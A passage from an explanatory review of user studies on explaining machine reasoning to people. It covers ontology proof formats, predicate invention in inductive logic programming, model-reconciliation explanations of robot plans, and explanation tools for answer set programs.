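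Study III compared proofs shown as trees with proofs written as text, each in a static and an interactive version, among 173 people. The proofs used nonsense sentences such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes" so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Neither scores nor ratings after each proof differed significantly between the formats. At the end, however, participants ranked static trees above static texts, and interactive trees above both kinds of text. These effects were very small and came mainly from people who had done well on the reasoning test. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the questions were too hard for most participants, and any real difference between the formats would have been difficult to detect.

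Study IV used simpler proofs with letters instead of nonsense words, and showed each of its 108 participants either only trees or only texts. The average score was 2.30 out of 6. This time the reasoning test did not predict performance on the proofs. The planned comparison depended on that link, so the researchers did not carry it out.

Only Study I of these four studies varied the length of the proof, so the evidence that people prefer short proofs comes from 16 students. The evidence that people prefer trees comes from a larger sample, but there was no sign that they understood trees better.

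### Studies V to VIII

*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) reported four more studies. The first two dealt with a different problem, conclusions that people expect but that do not follow. For example, an ontology may list only vegetarian ingredients for a pizza Margherita without implying that the pizza is vegetarian, because no axiom rules out further ingredients. One way to explain this is a counterexample, a situation in which every axiom is true but the expected conclusion is false. Another is abduction, which suggests axioms that would make the conclusion follow.

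Study V gave students one of these explanations or none, then asked them which similar statements followed from the ontology. The researchers had calculated that they needed 158 participants, but only 63 of the 447 students in the lecture course they recruited from took part. The average score out of 24 was 21.2 without an explanation, 21.5 with counterexamples and 20.8 with abduction. These differences were not significant. Scores were so high that an explanation had little room to improve them (a ceiling effect).

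In Study VI, first published in 2024, researchers interviewed 18 regular users of Protégé while they repaired small ontologies with each kind of explanation and with none. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred counterexamples.

Study VII returned to proofs and to the assumption behind Evonne's hiding feature. The researchers recruited 102 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 95 after excluding others for incomplete data or too many wrong answers. Each person studied two proofs in Evonne, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one proof, they watched a video that explained the background to about half of its steps. The video was meant to make them an "expert" on that proof and leave them a "novice"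 on the other.

Both proofs started fully folded, and the researchers told participants to click to reveal steps only when they needed to. Participants then filled in five blanks in a summary of the proof and rated the difficulty. If experts need less explanation, they should have clicked less, finished sooner and found the task easier.

None of this happened. The differences in clicks (p = 0.80), difficulty (p = 0.22) and time (p = 0.60) were all far from significant. Nor did an effect appear among the 80 people who made no mistakes. The researchers suggest several reasons:

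- One short video may not have made anyone feel like an expert, especially in a fictional world.
- The buttons may have tempted people to click whether they needed to or not.
- Some Prolific participants may have paid little attention.

Study VIII repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic, and interviewed them afterwards. Their difficulty ratings clustered around "slightly easy" for the expert task and "slightly difficult" for the novice task. This fits the original expectation, but seven people are too few to establish it.

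The interviews were more useful for explaining what had gone wrong. People could pass the test without looking at the proof, by guessing from the wording of the summary. Some had opened steps they already knew because they doubted what the video had told them. The instructions also conflicted, since people had to study the proof to fill in the blanks but were supposed to leave it folded. Some followed one instruction and some the other, so clicks did not measure how much explanation anyone needed. Practice also affected the times, as 77 of the 102 participants across Studies VII and VIII were faster on their second task, regardless of condition.

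### Does shortening have no effect, or did the studies miss it?

These results may mean that the form of a proof makes little difference to how well people understand it. The researchers varied the format, the subject matter and the participants, and never found a significant difference in performance. Study VII was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If people work through every step regardless of what they know, hiding steps may save less effort than designers hope.

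The other reading is that the studies could not have detected an effect, and the details mostly support it. The questions were too hard in Study III and too easy in Study V. Study IV lost its basis for comparison, and Study VII relied on a video that people did not trust and a measure that did not work. More importantly, none of these studies compared a long proof with a short one. Study VII gave everyone the same proofs and varied only what they knew beforehand, so a null result would not have shown that shortening is useless, even if the study had run without problems.

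This is not evidence that shortening works, and a pilot study on plant classification that found no effect is another reason for caution. However, a study that only counts correct answers could miss shorter response times, and length did affect response time in the experiments with alien recipes and medicines.

### Advice for future studies

Borgwardt and colleagues recommend testing the procedure on a few people from the intended population first, and asking them afterwards whether the instructions were clear. Such a pilot can show whether the tasks are too easy or too hard. Researchers should also check that their manipulation worked, for example that a video really did teach people what they needed to know. The paper favours supervised sessions, more repetitions of each condition and open questions alongside the scores. Many of the other choices involve a trade-off:

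| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised questionnaire | Fast, with more participants | People may misread the instructions |
| Participants trained in logic | Better data and less training | Hard to recruit |
| Familiar subject, such as pizza | Easy to understand | Prior knowledge can interfere |
| Made-up subject | Little interference from prior knowledge | Takes effort to invent consistently |
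| Letters or nonsense words | Clear logical structure | Strange to people without training in logic |
| Multiple-choice questions | Automatic marking | People can guess |

The advice to recruit people who know logic has a drawback not shown in the table. The researchers ultimately want to explain conclusions to experts in other fields, such as medicine, who may never have seen a formal proof. Explanations that help logicians may not help these experts, so results from logicians would need a further test.

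A direct test of shortening would randomly assign people a long or a short proof of the same entailment and record their time and accuracy on questions they cannot answer from the wording alone. A third group could see only the justification. Alrabbaa and colleagues expected a larger effect from that comparison than from comparing trees with texts, but none of the eight studies made it.

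## Learned logic programs: when a new concept helps people and when it harms them

Researchers studying learned logic programs have made a comparison close to the one missing from the ontology studies. They gave people longer and shorter versions of the same rules and measured how well people could use each version. The programs learned these rules from examples, unlike MYCIN, whose rules were written by experts.

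### Inventing the concept of a parent

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. An ILP system receives background facts, along with positive and negative examples of a concept. It searches for rules that, together with the facts, imply every positive example and no negative one.

Suppose that the facts describe a family tree, in which Jake is Alice's father and Alice is Ted's mother. For the concept "grandparent", the pair Jake and Ted is a positive example, and the pair Ted and Jake is a negative one. If the facts mention only fathers and mothers, the system needs four rules:

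1. X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y.
2. X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the mother of Y.
3. X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the father of Y.
4. X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of Z and Z is the mother of Y.

A predicate is a property or relation, such as "is the father of". In predicate invention, the system adds a predicate that its background knowledge did not contain. With a new relation called "inv", three rules are enough:

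1. X is a grandparent of Y if X is an inv of Z and Z is an inv of Y.
2. X is an inv of Y if X is the father of Y.
3. X is an inv of Y if X is the mother of Y.

Inventing the relation "parent" is a form of clustering, since it merges fathers and mothers into a broader term. With or without this relation, the program gives the same answer for every pair of people. *Learning higher-order logic programs* (2019) compares predicate invention to writing a helper function to avoid repeating code or to make a program more readable.

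Metagol, an ILP system used in several of the experiments below, finds such rules by filling in templates. One template is "P holds between X and Y if Q holds between X and Z, and R holds between Z and Y". Metagol can replace Q and R with relations it already has, such as "father", or with a new symbol, which it must then define with further rules. It tries smaller programs first, so it tends to invent a concept when doing so reduces the number of rules.

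*Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) points out that invented predicates carry placeholder names such as "inv", and proposes using language models to rename them. A good name would save readers from working out what the predicate means, but a bad one could make correct rules misleading. If a model named the parent predicate "guardian", the program would still give the right answers, but readers would have the wrong idea of who counts as a grandparent.

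### Michie's test for machine learning

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe as follows:

- **Weak:** the system makes better predictions as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who studied the data alone.

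Most modern machine learning meets the weak criterion, and ILP meets the strong one. The ultra-strong criterion is about people, so inspecting the program can't show whether it is met. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that meeting it should be a central objective for AI systems that do scientific research, so that their discoveries improve the later work of human scientists.

To test the criterion, researchers needed to measure how well people understand a program. They borrowed the idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. They defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again.

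### Does an invented concept make rules easier to use?

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested this in April 2016 with 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. The researchers excluded students who had not finished or had mostly answered "don't know", which left 78.

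Each student worked through rules for four concepts: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. In the rules, "p" stood for the target concept, and two of each student's four problems included the invented parent relation, "p1". Some students saw familiar words such as "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw only codes such as "q1" and "q2". For each concept, the students answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between Bill and Bob. They also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, either before or after the questions.

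Invention shortens some of these programs much more than others. The researchers measured length by counting every occurrence of a predicate or variable. The table gives this count for each program, and the average score out of 7 for students who named p correctly and for those who named it incorrectly.

| Concept | Length without / with the parent relation | Score with correct name | Score with wrong name |
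|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 / 21 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 36 / 21 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 / 24 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 / 27 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The parent relation did not help in general. The best case for it was great-grandparent, where it replaces eight rules with three. Even there, only students who saw codes and had to name the concept after answering the questions scored higher with it, by about 1.6 points, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Cutting a program to a quarter of its length therefore brought surprisingly little benefit. This fits the experiments with alien recipes and medicines, in which new concepts slowed readers down.

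The grandfather results are hard to interpret for another reason. As printed in both papers, the version with the parent relation makes X a grandfather of Y if X is a parent of Y's father, which describes any grandparent on the father's side, including a grandmother. If the students saw this rule, it may partly explain why only 28 of 78 named the concept correctly.

Familiar words seemed to help more than invented concepts did. For all four concepts, scores were higher with "father" and "mother" than with codes, though the difference was significant only for grandfather. Students who found the right name for p also answered significantly more questions correctly, as the table shows. In an earlier pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes on their answer sheets, and some wrote down names for the relations before anyone asked them to.

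The evidence that a good name makes rules easier to use is weaker than it looks. Telling students to think of a name first did not generally improve their scores. Muggleton and colleagues, who report the same experiment, acknowledge that being able to answer the questions may instead make it easier to name the concept. The scores in the table also depend on the name for the whole concept, such as "grandparent", so they do not measure the effect of naming the invented parent relation. A direct test would give some readers the word "parent" and others the placeholder.

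### Learning rules for a made-up chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues then tested the ultra-strong criterion itself. They disguised the grandparent problem as made-up chemistry, and students had to work out when a combination of substances was "exothermic". The 43 students, again from Osnabrück, knew Prolog and logic but not ILP.

One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from the examples. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. The researchers left this student out of the score comparison. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. After seeing the rules that Metagol had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24 on a similar test.

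Some of this improvement could have come from practice. A second group of 21 students therefore did an unrelated task first and then saw the learned rules immediately. They scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24 and still far above 1.76.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It meets Michie's definition, but finding a rule from a few examples is much harder than applying one someone gives you. The result shows that people with some training can read a short learned program and use it correctly. The students apparently saw the version with four rules, so the improvement is not evidence for predicate invention.

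### The cognitive window

A learned program might teach people, but it might also confuse them. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who received it minus the average accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. An explanation is beneficial if this difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

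One proposal is that an explanation can help only within a "cognitive window" bounded by how hard the rules are to learn and how hard they are to apply.

The first bound assumes that people learn rules somewhat like an ILP system, by searching a hypothesis space, the set of all programs they might consider. Suppose there are m templates, p known predicates and at most j conditions in each rule. Each rule has m × p¹⁺ʲ possible forms, because the learner chooses a template and fills in one predicate for the conclusion and one for each condition. A program of n rules has (m × p¹⁺ʲ)ⁿ possible forms. If n is the largest number of rules that everyone in a group can take in, this number is the group's bound. An explanation that requires a larger space should be harmful.

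For the game in their experiment, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, which gives 32 possible forms for each rule. A four-rule program has about a million possible forms, and a seven-rule program has about 34 billion.

The second bound concerns the effort of applying the rules. The researchers measure it by adding up the lengths of all the statements a person has to process. A variable has length 1, a constant's length is its number of characters, and a relation's length is 1 plus the length of whatever it relates. A noughts-and-crosses board therefore has length 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. The explanation should help only if this total is lower for the explained rules than for a simple solution that uses the minimum number of basic concepts.

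If X holds two opposite corners and O holds the centre and a third corner, X can win by taking the last corner. One way to see this is to count pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The move gives X two pairs and leaves O with none, so O can't win at once and can block only one of X's lines. The cost of checking pairs is 13 for each player, or 26 in total.

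Without the concept of a pair, X has to look ahead:

1. O has four possible replies. For each one, X imagines the new board (21) and checks whether O has won (11), which comes to 128 for all four.
2. For each reply, X then has to find a winning answer, which costs at least another 32 each time, or 128 in total.

The figure for looking ahead is therefore at least 256, about ten times as high. For an immediate win, however, both methods consist of making a move that completes a line, so an explanation saves no work and should not help.

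### An explanation that made players worse

Ai and colleagues first tried their explanations on noughts and crosses with university students, schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the younger children seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has exactly the same structure. Players take turns to occupy nine territories, and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource.

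The explanations came from MIPlain, an ILP system that learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The researchers supplied MIPlain with the concept of a pair and taught the same concept to all participants, including those who learned without explanations.

Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also received text and pictures explaining why the right move worked and the other did not. Of the 90 online workers, the main analysis covered 58 whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

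| Positions | Few enough rules? | Less effort than the simple solution? | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Win in two moves | Yes | Yes | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | No | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The three-move strategy shows why an explanation might do harm. A player has to make a move that creates exactly one pair, expect the opponent to break it up, and then be in a position to win in two moves. The full strategy takes seven rules to write out. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of it and made mistakes when they used it. The explanation was correct and faithful, but it still left people worse off than no explanation would have.

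The pattern matches the cognitive window, but the test was less strict than it appears. The researchers used participants' written descriptions from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in. Online workers rarely described more than one of the relevant conditions and students rarely more than two, so the researchers inferred limits of two and four rules respectively. A stronger test would set the limit in advance and then predict the results for new people. There were also three kinds of position, which made a significant result by chance more likely. A simple correction would require p to be below 0.017, and only the harmful effect would pass. A separate sample of students left just nine people to analyse, two of whom had learned alone, so it is too small to confirm or contradict the main result.

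People who played better could not necessarily explain the strategy. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from online workers given explanations met the standard for high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those given none. No descriptions met the standard for three-move wins.

### Teaching the parts in the right order

Teaching the parts of a long explanation first might keep it within the window. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists. A program that has already learned to merge can express sorting in three rules instead of five. It has eight predicates to choose from instead of six, but the search is still smaller, with 8³ = 512 combinations instead of 6⁵ = 7,776 by a simplified count. Merging plays the same role here as "parent" does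 in the family tree.

Participants arranged pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance scale to compare two at a time. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and half learned in the opposite order. Within each half, some also received explanations of merging that were based on learned rules. The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average.

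People sorted significantly better if they had learned merging first (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had expected no effect on merging, because the learned rules were already the simplest solution and so could not save effort.

The order of teaching may not fully explain the difference. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had just practised sorting, while the others had done the merging task in between. The researchers acknowledge that people tend to remember recent material better.

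They also compared each person's weighings with the steps of standard sorting algorithms. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and received explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method, rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Their quicksort-like answers scored higher than their other answers. In the group with the same order but no explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9, without a significant advantage in score. Explanations may have influenced how people sorted even though they did not raise average scores. However, the researchers examined many strategies and reported the most distinctive changes, which makes chance findings more likely.

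### Explanations written by language models

In all these studies, people had to design the explanations or read the rules directly. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the design of explanations. An ILP system used five invented predicates to learn a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, where the best test is the one that comes closest to halving the set of possible faults. Language models then translated the program into plain English and gave its predicates intuitive names. Three models, two of which had helped write the explanations, rated the results. Human experts then checked the top-rated explanations for errors and chose among them.

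The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 received explanations from the language models and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone trained on circuits and then chose the first test to carry out in 15 new problems. Some problems involved circuits, and others involved a blocked water system or a search for a number in an ordered list.

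Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference in any of the three settings. In a further analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the expert explanations led to better results on circuits than no explanation (p = 0.046) or the language models' version (p = 0.038). This analysis was exploratory, and its groups were small and based on a single problem, so the result needs to be replicated.

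Language models acting as judges had rated explanations written by language models above the hand-made templates of the earlier studies, which they scored as less accessible and less educational. Yet these longer, better-structured explanations did not help people choose better tests. Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanations demanded more effort than the task itself, in line with the cognitive window and cognitive load theory. The models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best available. Newer ones might write more useful explanations, but these would still have to be tested on people, since high ratings from language models did not predict learning here.

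## Planning robots: explaining a plan at the user's level of detail

In the experiments on learned programs, everyone in a group received the same explanation. Researchers in automated planning have tried to tailor explanations to what each user already knows. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and it can be used to control a robot. People who work with the robot usually have a simpler picture of its task, so a sensible plan can look strange to them.

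*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to its base before driving to a viewpoint to observe a sandstorm. Its supervisor asks why it did not go straight there. Most supervisors would be satisfied to hear that the rover needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for 30 minutes. The lead designer of its software might need only the number of the current pack to work out the rest.

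### Model reconciliation

Planning researchers call this approach model reconciliation. The robot has a model of its task and an estimate of the user's model. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model that makes the robot's plan look reasonable. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) compares this to a physician who explains a diagnosis more technically to a colleague than to the patient. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that in studies that displayed planning problems on maps, people understood such explanations and considered them necessary.

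The original 2017 method assumed that the robot already had the user's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, since users would have to describe everything they believe about the task. Sreedharan and colleagues assume only that the user's model is a simplified version of the robot's, with some facts missing.

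### A robot and a blocked corridor

A planning model consists of facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make facts true or false. A plan works if each action's preconditions hold just before that action happens and the goal holds at the end.

Suppose that a hospital robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. A broken bed blocks the direct corridor, no porter is on duty to move it, and the robot's battery is low. The robot has five actions:

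| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive along the corridor | At pharmacy, corridor clear | At ward, not at pharmacy |
| Call the porter | Porter on duty | Corridor clear |
| Drive to the lobby | At pharmacy | At lobby, not at pharmacy |
| Charge | At lobby | Battery charged |
| Drive from the lobby to the ward | At lobby, battery charged | At ward, not at lobby |

The robot plans to drive to the lobby, charge there and continue to the ward. A nurse sees it leave in the wrong direction and asks why it did not take the corridor. The nurse's alternative plan, "drive along the corridor", is the foil.

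A program simplifies the model by removing a fact from the starting state, the goal and every action. Without "corridor clear", the robot only has to be at the pharmacy to drive along the corridor, so the nurse's plan works.

The nurse might be unaware of three facts: whether the corridor is clear, whether a porter is on duty and whether the battery has enough charge. A model can include or omit each fact, which gives 2³ = 8 possible models. These models form a lattice with the full model at the bottom and the model without any of the three facts at the top, and each step up drops one fact.

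### From a question to the smallest explanation

The nurse's question helps to locate the nurse in the lattice:

1. The program tests the nurse's plan in the lattice. The plan fails in the four models that include "corridor clear", so the nurse presumably has one of the other four.
2. The program starts from the simplest of these, which has none of the three facts.
3. It looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the plan fail. Adding the porter or the battery makes no difference, because the nurse's plan uses neither. Adding "corridor clear" is enough.
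4. It tells the nurse that the corridor is not clear, that the robot can only drive along it when it is, and that a porter can clear it.

The program still cannot determine which of the four models the nurse has, but it doesn't need to. Three of them only add conditions to the simplest one, so anything that makes the plan fail in the simplest model also makes it fail in the others.

The nurse may then ask why the robot did not call the porter. A plan that calls the porter fails once the model includes "porter on duty", so the program explains that fact next. A nurse who already knew about the bed might have asked this question first and received the more detailed answer.

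Ruling out a single plan never takes more than one added fact, because one unmet condition is enough to stop the plan. If the user proposes several plans, finding the smallest set of facts that rules them all out is NP-complete. A faster method repeatedly adds the fact that rules out the most remaining plans per change it makes to the user's model.

*Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) tested both approaches on standard planning problems. In satellite problems with four proposed plans, the faster method's explanations scored about 1.4% worse than the best possible ones and took about 68% less time to find. In rover problems with one proposed plan, the best explanation made 3.6 changes to the user's model on average, compared with about 169 to explain everything the user might not know.

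### Why failure carries over to the full model

The explanation would be misleading if the nurse's plan failed only because of the simplification. Dropping facts cannot cause this, for the following reasons:

1. Take any plan that works in the full model. The preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes.
2. The simplified model has the same preconditions except for the dropped facts, so the remaining ones also hold there.
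3. Each action changes the remaining facts exactly as before, so the next action can go ahead too.
4. At the end, whatever remains of the goal holds.

Every plan that works in the full model therefore works in the simplified one, so a plan that fails in the simplified model also fails in the full one. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) extends this to whole tasks. If no plan reaches the goal in the simplified model, none does in the full model. Researchers use similar reasoning to explain unsolvable puzzles in answer set programming.

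A simplified model can show that a plan fails, but not that it will work. For example, in a model without "battery charged", the robot can drive through the lobby without stopping, but in reality it cannot.

The same reasoning covers alternatives that would work but cost more. The simplified model gives each action the lowest cost it could have in the full model. If the user's plan is too expensive in the simplified model, it must also be too expensive in the full one.

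These explanations are faithful only in that they give a real obstacle to the user's plan. They don't trace the planner's search, which may never have included that plan. They can also leave out a second obstacle. Suppose the corridor also had a ramp that the robot could climb only with a charged battery. The explanation that a bed blocks the corridor would still be true, but the nurse might move the bed and find that the robot goes to the lobby anyway. Dana would have had the same problem after returning the overdue book.

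Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) generalize the method in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*. They warn that an extremely simple model with no connection to the original would amount to a lie, so they require that anything impossible in the simplified model also be impossible in the original. The system must also tell users that the model is a simplification and, where possible, how it differs from the original. For example, a robot cook can explain that it cannot make cake batter because it has no whisk. It can leave out its arm movements, since it would still need a whisk even if it could move perfectly.

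### Do simpler explanations save effort?

The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues includes a user study in which 28 students played a version of Sokoban, a computer game where the player pushes boxes to marked places. In this version the students first had to turn on a switch, but nobody told them what each action required. Whenever they tried an impossible action, the game displayed an explanation.

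Half the students saw the complete state of the game, all the preconditions and the full model. The others saw a simplified version built around one unmet precondition, which the program chose at random if there were several. If these students made another mistake, the program kept the earlier facts and added more.

| Average result | Full explanations | Simplified explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the game | 201 seconds | 164 seconds |
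| Overall workload | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Contribution of mental demand to workload | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Mental demand accounted for most of the difference. Both groups played the same game, so if the difference is real, it came from the explanations, which suggests a lower extraneous load.

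However, each group had only 14 people, and the paper reports no statistical test, so chance could explain the result. The program also chose facts from the failed move instead of searching the lattice. The study supports shorter explanations but does not show that locating the user in the lattice helps.

Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) asked online workers which explanations they preferred when a request was impossible. Their method identifies a subgoal, a step that every solution needs, that the system cannot achieve. For instance, a taxi service could tell four friends that they need two taxis because new city rules allow only two passengers in each.

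Two experiments each asked people to choose among three explanations, two of which mentioned the subgoal, so random choices would have favored the subgoal about 67% of the time. In one, 37 of 39 people preferred an explanation with the subgoal, either alone or with a failed example plan, to a list of three failed plans, which is clearly above chance. In the other, about 75% of 60 people preferred an explanation with the subgoal to a single failed plan, which is not clearly above chance.

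People also seem to use abstraction when they explain plans. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people why a restriction made a plan worse or a task impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94%) corresponded to dropping some detail of the problem. *Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a truck that has to take a longer route because it is too heavy for a bridge. If dropping the weight limit makes the two plans equally good, the limit explains the difference.

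The 94% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any reason that mentioned a feature of the task could count. People also gave wrong reasons, and 48 of the 265 abstractions that the researchers identified had nothing to do with the difference. Krarup and colleagues note that nobody has compared the abstraction-based methods directly.

### Using terms that the user knows

Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, fit explanations to a user's vocabulary. Their program has a list of terms that the user knows and, if available, an estimate of what the user believes. It works as follows:

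1. It finds an explanation by model reconciliation. This may add statements to the user's model and remove false ones.
2. It forgets terms that are neither in the user's vocabulary nor in the conclusion.
3. It stops when the explanation is no longer than a set limit. If no choice of terms achieves this, it tries another explanation.

Forgetting works here much as it does in ontology proofs. Suppose the robot's explanation contains three statements:

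- A bed is standing outside Room 12.
- If a bed is standing outside Room 12, sensor zone 4 is occupied.
- If sensor zone 4 is occupied, the robot cannot use the corridor.

A nurse has probably never heard of sensor zone 4. When the program forgets it, the last two statements combine into "if a bed is standing outside Room 12, the robot cannot use the corridor". The conclusion still follows, and the explanation is one statement shorter. Deleting the zone from a planning model would instead make the robot appear able to use the corridor.

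The limit on length prevents the program from forgetting too much. If the user knew none of the terms, forgetting all of them could reduce the explanation to "the robot cannot use the corridor because it cannot use the corridor". But the limit also makes the program stop once the explanation is short enough, even if it still contains unfamiliar terms.

Vasileiou and Yeoh tested personalised explanations with 120 people recruited online. Participants supervised an imaginary robot and read an explanation of why it had unexpectedly sent data to their station. The researchers had replaced some terms with Greek letters and told each participant what one, two or three of the letters meant. Of the 40 people who knew each number of letters, 20 read an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and 20 read the standard one. Participants then rated seven statements from 1 to 5, and the table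 gives the average ratings for two of them.

| Letters explained | "Helped me understand": personalised / standard | "Could explain it to someone else": personalised / standard |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.90 / 2.65 | 3.95 / 2.10 |
| Two | 4.45 / 2.60 | 4.05 / 2.30 |
| Three | 3.60 / 2.70 | 3.35 / 2.75 |

With one or two letters, the personalised version scored significantly higher on all seven statements. With three letters, it scored significantly higher on only three statements, mainly because its own ratings were lower. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalisation may help less as the vocabulary grows.

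The baseline was easy to beat, since people were unlikely to be satisfied with an explanation full of undefined symbols. The study also collected only ratings and did not test whether people understood the robot better.

### When the estimate of the user is wrong

A robot may give a needlessly long explanation if it underestimates what the user knows, or leave out something essential if it overestimates it. For example, when a nurse asks why the robot avoided the corridor, a robot that wrongly assumes the nurse knows about the bed might say only that no porter is on duty, which makes no sense as an answer.

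One solution is to give an explanation that works for several possible user models, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* calls a conformant explanation. The lattice method gives an explanation that works for every model in which the user's plan would succeed.

Explaining a plan is harder when the user has false beliefs. A nurse may think that calling a porter always clears the corridor, when in fact the call goes unanswered if nobody is on duty. Or the nurse may be wrong about where the robot is. In the second case, the nurse's model contains an error and is no longer a simplified version of the robot's.

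The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues shows that the method can still refute the nurse's plan if the lattice covers every fact in the robot's model. Once the nurse has correct information about a fact that stops the plan, no other false belief can make the plan work. But the explanation has to describe every use of that fact, including those the nurse already knows, and it may leave other false beliefs uncorrected. The method also assumes that every fact in the user's model is in the robot's model. If the nurse suggests a side door that the robot's model lacks, the lattice offers no way to discuss it.

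Like Evonne's lists of known terms, a vocabulary list can also be wrong, because someone may recognise a term without knowing what it means for the task.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* uses a language model to predict how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's data. Users therefore don't have to describe their beliefs, and the method can also cover disagreements about the starting situation, such as where an object is. However, the prediction can be wrong, and the argument about failure in simplified models does not rule out such errors.

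Users could also help correct the program's estimate of what they know. Vasileiou and Yeoh propose a dialogue in which people point to part of an explanation, ask for more or less detail, or dispute it. The program would use their responses to update its estimate, but the researchers left this for future work.

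## Answer set programs: which details can be removed or merged

A simplified planning model can show that a plan fails, but not that it will work. A shortened set of rules has to meet a stricter standard to explain why something is the case, such as why a program assigns a flower to a certain class. Researchers have defined standards for shortening answer set programs, starting with a loose one that is mainly useful for explaining failure.

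### Answer sets and the tools that explain them

In answer set programming, a programmer describes a problem with facts and rules, and a solver computes the answer sets. Each answer set is one solution. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, use an example based on the tale of the Bremen Town Musicians. In plain words, its rules are:

- D1: A donkey over the age of 10 is old.
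- D2: The owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician.
- D3: A donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it.

"Unless" stands for default negation, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot derive it. The program has two answer sets for a donkey aged 25. The owner sells the donkey in one, and the donkey is a musician in the other. Programmers can also write choice rules, which allow a statement without requiring it, and constraints, which rule out unwanted solutions.

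The rules do not say what to do first, so there is no obvious list of steps to print. Most explanation tools instead take a finished answer set and work out how the rules support it. A tool called xclingo looks for a rule behind each statement and links the statement to the conditions of that rule, without letting statements support each other in a circle. If the owner sells the donkey, the output amounts to this:

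- The owner sells the donkey (D2).
  - It is a donkey.
  - It is old (D1).
    - It is a donkey.
    - It is 25.

xclingo's explanation omits the condition that the donkey is not a musician, because xclingo only explains statements that are true in the answer set. A reader could not tell from this explanation alone that being a musician would save the donkey. xASP2 would include the musician condition as an assumption. It first computes what must be false in every answer set, then finds a minimal set of other statements that must be assumed false. s(CASP) works backwards from a question, much as MYCIN did, and its proofs can also show why something is false.

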